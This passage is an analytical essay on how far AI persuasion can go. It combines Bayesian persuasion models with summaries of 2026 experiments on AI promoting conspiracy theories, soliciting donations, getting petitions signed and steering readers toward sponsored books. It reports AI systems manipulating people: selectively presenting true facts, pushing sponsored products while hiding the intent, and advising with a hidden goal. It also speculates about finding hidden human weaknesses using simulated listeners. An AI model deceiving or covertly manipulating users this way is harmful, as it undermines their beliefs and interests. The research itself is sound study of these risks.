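However, researchers have found odd styles of play that beat Go programs which easily defeat human champions in normal games. Being very good at a task evidently doesn't rule out serious weaknesses that nobody has noticed. People are good at resisting ordinary persuasion, but they might also have hidden weaknesses, and a thorough enough search might find messages that exploit them.

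However, the researchers who found the weakness could play a very large number of games against a frozen program, which stayed the same after every failed attempt. A persuader cannot reset a person and replay the conversation. A listener who has turned down one approach remembers it and may be more suspicious of the next.

A persuader with millions of users could get around part of this problem by trying each message on different people. That would work only for weaknesses that many people share, and only until people began to warn each other. The persuader could instead practise on simulated listeners, which it could reset, if they resembled real people closely enough.

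Handicap chess shows that this second route can work. Leela learned to exploit human players by training against an imitation of them. But records of human games include the results, while most records of persuasion don't show whether it worked. The weaknesses Leela exploits are also familiar. People miss things in complicated positions, particularly when they are short of time.

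## Prior beliefs, interests and social setting

A persuader has to start from whatever the listener already believes, whereas every game of chess starts from the same position. Some listeners' beliefs may leave any persuader with no chance of success. In one economic model, the listener's prior, meaning what she believes beforehand and how firmly, sets an exact limit on how often a persuader can succeed.

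### The prosecutor's best strategy

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge initially puts the chance of guilt at 30% and will convict if guilt seems at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides which tests to order and which witnesses to question, but he must by law report everything he finds.

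If he investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If his investigation reveals the whole truth, she convicts 30% of the time. He does best with a test that incriminates every guilty defendant and also three in seven of the innocent ones. The share of defendants it incriminates is then

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

Half of these defendants are guilty (0.3 out of 0.6), which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60% of all defendants even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions.

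No other investigation would do better. If the judge expected the evidence to make her more suspicious on average, she should be more suspicious already. Her belief after seeing the evidence must therefore average out at her prior. Suppose the evidence brings her to the threshold in a share *q* of cases. Even if her belief falls to zero in all the others, the average is *q* × threshold, which can't exceed the prior. So, when the prior is below the threshold,

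highest possible success rate = prior / threshold

| Prior | Limit if she acts at 50% confidence | Limit if she acts at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 11% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 1.1% |

This leaves little room for skill. With a threshold of 0.5, the best possible prosecutor gets only twice as many convictions as one who reveals the truth. More time wouldn't help him, because any test he might order after seeing the first results could have been part of his original plan, as Kamenica (2019) points out in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*. Even permission to lie wouldn't help. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other form of communication, including cheap talk like the builder's, gives the persuader a larger gain.

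The prosecutor's success is also fragile. When the judge convicts, she is exactly undecided, so one more piece of evidence for the defence would change her mind.

### How real listeners differ from the judge

The limit applies to a listener who shares the persuader's prior beliefs, updates her beliefs correctly and knows how he chose what to show her. These conditions roughly hold for a drug trial whose design the company must register in advance, but much less so for an ordinary conversation, because the listener seldom knows what the persuader has left out.

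Suppose the judge's prior probability of guilt is only 0.01, and the prosecutor has a supply of tests, each of which incriminates 60% of guilty people and 40% of innocent ones. Each incriminating result should multiply the odds of guilt by 60/40, or 1.5, so twelve of them would raise the odds from 1 to 99 to better than even. Getting twelve incriminating results against an innocent person takes about 30 tests on average. If the prosecutor reports only those twelve, and the judge doesn't realise that there were others, the prosecutor can get almost anybody convicted, whereas the model would have limited him to convicting 2% of defendants.

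An AI system can produce dozens of claims for either side of an argument. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans, each of whom chose a theory they were unsure about. In the first experiment, belief started at an average of 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when told to argue for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when told to argue against it.

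An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. People who updated correctly and knew how the AI chose its claims would not, on average, have become more confident in false theories. The participants therefore did not meet the model's conditions, so its limit did not apply to them.

Lying explains only part of the effect. When Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate information, its effect in favour of conspiracies fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. In about 15% of these conversations, the AI didn't argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect, apparently by presenting only the true facts that seemed to support it.

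### Uncertain listeners and firm opponents

Costello and colleagues chose people who were unsure, so their results provide little evidence about firm priors. One participant started at 49 on the theory that the government controls behaviour with trails from aircraft, and reached 99 after talking to the AI. After a second conversation that corrected the false claims, the participant ended at 10. Someone who moves that far in both directions within one session probably had no settled view beforehand.

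A rough calculation shows how much a person's starting belief could matter. Moving from 55 to 68.6 multiplies the odds that a theory is true by about 1.8. If a conversation had the same effect on the odds for someone who started at 1%, that person would end at about 1.8%. Real sceptics may not update so neatly, but an argument that sways undecided people may have little effect on those who are nearly certain.

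In a later experiment with undecided people, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in conspiracies by 16 to 23 points, compared with 11.9 points for GPT-4o. The comparison is loose because the participants came from a separate sample. A fourth model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories and reduced belief in them by 14 points.

In the 2026 contest between AI and human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues report that 48% of listeners who initially opposed the persuader's position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. The AI's lead over humans was larger for listeners who agreed less at the start: 8.7 percentage points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points at the 75th. It was also somewhat larger for listeners who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, against 5.4 for those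 who knew more).

The AI's lead was largest among opponents, which suggests that skill doesn't work only on people who need little persuading. Hackenburg and colleagues note, though, that listeners who already agreed had less room to move. The count of converts also treats a listener who goes from 45 to 55 the same as one who goes from 5 to 95. The debaters had picked the proposals they expected to argue best, which may have excluded the subjects on which people were hardest to persuade. Converting nearly half of the opponents of a policy proposal doesn't show that an AI could talk people out of a lifelong religious faith.

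### Interests and the cost of being wrong

In the model, the listener's interests determine the threshold. Suppose an investment will gain £1,000 if an adviser's claim is true and lose £9,000 if it is false. The investor should accept only if the claim's probability is at least

possible loss / (possible loss + possible gain) = 9,000 / 10,000 = 0.9

If she initially gives the claim a 5% chance of being true, even the best adviser can persuade her at most 5.6% of the time. With equal gains and losses, the limit would be 10%. The high stakes nearly halve the limit, but it is low mainly because she doubted the claim to begin with.

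Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. This prediction is about actions rather than opinions, and three sets of experiments from 2026 measured what people did.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a British company that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each listener had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. The AI was told to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve.

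Listeners who talked to the AI gave 21.3 percentage points more of their bonus than a control group, while those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 points more. The AI's lead was 14.7 points (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1), or about 15p per person. It persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more. The company had experience in this task, so the result is a better test of professional skill than the policy conversations were. But canvassers used to meeting people in person may be less effective when typing.

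In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI systems ask people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate website and agreeing to receive emails from the organisation. The experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. Talking to the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a control conversation.

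The strategy that changed opinions the most was different from the one that got the most signatures. In the second experiment, telling the AI to supply information about the issue was among the most effective ways to raise support for the petition, but it increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. Letting the AI combine all seven strategies tested separately, including emotional appeals and help with planning when and how to act, increased signing the most, by 23.7 points. Across models and instructions, effects on support and effects on signing were almost uncorrelated (0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other). These correlations are based on only 15 and 8 conditions, and signing varied so little between strategies that chance could have hidden a real relationship.

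The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but it increased signing mainly among people who had. These supporters didn't need to change their beliefs to sign, so the limit in the prosecutor example has little bearing on the increase.

### Choosing a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied purchases by asking 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to pick one from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they picked. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book and how accurately they could later name the books the system had promoted. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero for accuracy.

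| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search results, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

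The chatbot persuaded readers partly by making the other books sound less appealing. Warnings about those books and dull descriptions of them predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than praise for the sponsored books did. The labels disclosed the commercial motive but had no statistically significant effect on what readers chose. However, readers had little reason to be careful, since the worst outcome was a slightly less enjoyable book.

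Salvi and colleagues also offered each person $1 in place of the book. In each of the five groups, between 30% and 39% kept the book, and the differences between groups were not significant. The researchers take this as a sign of genuine conviction, because people who had given in only superficially would have taken the money more often. Another explanation is that most people cared little about any of the books. In either case, the persuasion changed which book people chose without detectably increasing their willingness to give up $1 for it. After learning which books were sponsored, about 5% of the people in the persuasion groups switched from the book to the money.

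None of these three studies tests whether an AI can get people to act against their own interests. The donors gave at most £1 to a respected charity, the signers often supported the cause already, and the readers exchanged one book for another.

The quiz experiment comes closer, since people lost money by accepting wrong answers and accepted more of them from Claude than from paid human amateurs. The experiment with an AI adviser that had a hidden goal also comes closer, although it had no human advisers for comparison. But in both cases people were mistaken about what would benefit them. Deceiving people about their interests is surely easier than getting them to sacrifice interests they understand. Narayanan and Kapoor don't say which of the two they mean, and no experiment here compares AI with trained humans at either.

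### How long the effects last

In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues invited the listeners from their contest with human experts to a follow-up survey. Of these listeners, 2,782 rated the proposals again.

| | Effect immediately afterwards, pp | Effect at follow-up, pp (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |

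The AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive than the humans, but about six-sevenths of its original effect had disappeared. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, listeners received a new £1 bonus, and neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much people gave.

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If the effect kept shrinking to about 39% of its size each month, less than 1% would remain after five months (0.39⁵ ≈ 0.009). In the later survey, about 14% remained, with most measurements taken even later than five months. The models and issues differed, but the comparison suggests that most of the effect fades quickly and a small part lasts much longer.

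Listeners who updated correctly would not drift back like this. Someone who expects to believe a claim less in six months, without knowing of any particular evidence to come, should believe it less now. So the immediate effect probably overstates how much the conversation changed people's settled opinions.

Repeated conversations could make up for some of the decay. Suppose each adds 12.9 points and 39% of the total survives until the next one a month later. The effect just after a conversation would then level off at

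12.9 / (1 − 0.39) ≈ 21 points

and would fall to about 8 points before the next. This assumes that a tenth conversation works as well as the first, which Hackenburg and colleagues haven't tested. But even on that generous assumption, the effect doesn't grow without limit.

### Forgetting or other people

A listener who changes her mind goes back to the family, colleagues and news sources that helped form her original opinion. If they pull her back towards it, they limit persuasion in a way that no skill within the conversation can overcome. But she may also drift back because she forgets what she heard. Someone who was given 37 claims in 14 minutes may remember only a few of them ten months later, regardless of her social surroundings.

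The follow-up surveys can't separate these explanations because they recorded what people believed, but not what they remembered or whom they had talked to. An experiment could do so by reminding some listeners of the arguments before the second survey. If forgetting caused the decay, the reminder should restore much of the effect. If other people caused it, listeners whose friends agreed with the new opinion should keep it longer.

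The conspiracy experiments show that opposing arguments can remove an effect before people have had time to forget. In the first experiment, immediately after the AI argued for a conspiracy theory, another conversation corrected its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. Friends who disagree could in principle do the same, although few would reply to every false claim. Forgetting seems the simpler explanation for most of the decay, since listeners would forget even if they never discussed the subject again, but the evidence doesn't rule out a large social effect.

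Social setting has a clearer influence on what people are willing to say. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues asked 1,272 people to write a social media post about their chosen theory before and after the conversation, and to rate how likely they were to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for the theory, that share rose by less than 9 percentage points, which could have been due to chance, even though private belief rose by more than 20 points on the 100-point scale.

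People may have worried about their reputations, or been more careful about a claim when others would see it. The posts were hypothetical, so real behaviour could differ. But a persuader gains much less from convincing people in private if they won't repeat what they now believe.

### Charismatic leaders and their circumstances

How far an idea spreads depends on what each new believer does next. Suppose every person who is won over goes on to win over *m* others on average, each of whom does the same. If *m* is less than 1, then

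total followers for each person won directly = 1 / (1 − *m*)

With *m* at 0.9 the total is 10, and with *m* at 0.95 it is 20. If each follower talks to ten people, these values correspond to convincing 9% and 9.5% of them. A slightly better message could therefore double a movement's size, but so could a slightly more receptive public. Two leaders with very different followings may have been almost equally persuasive.

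Adolf Hitler's rise supports the claim that charismatic leaders owed much of their success to circumstance. He is the usual example of terrifying persuasive power. His party won 2.6% of the German vote in 1928 and 37% in July 1932, after the Depression had put millions out of work. His skill as a speaker can't have changed nearly as much as the country did. The psychologist Carl Jung thought that Hitler expressed what many Germans already felt, in which case they might have found another leader without him. Once in power, he also controlled the radio and the press, as rulers with personality cults generally do, so his later popularity is even weaker evidence of his skill.

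Circumstance is only part of the explanation, however. Other German parties faced the same crisis and gained far less from it. Organisation, violence and luck contributed to the difference, and the leader's ability probably did too. A crisis may create an opportunity that only an unusually persuasive person can use.

The petition experiments fit this pattern on a small scale, since the AI got signatures mainly from people who already sympathised. An AI system could not cause an economic depression by talking, so if leaders need such conditions, better arguments alone would not give it a comparable following. But unlike a human leader, who has one career in one country, a system that talked to millions of people in many countries could detect where an audience was becoming receptive and focus there.
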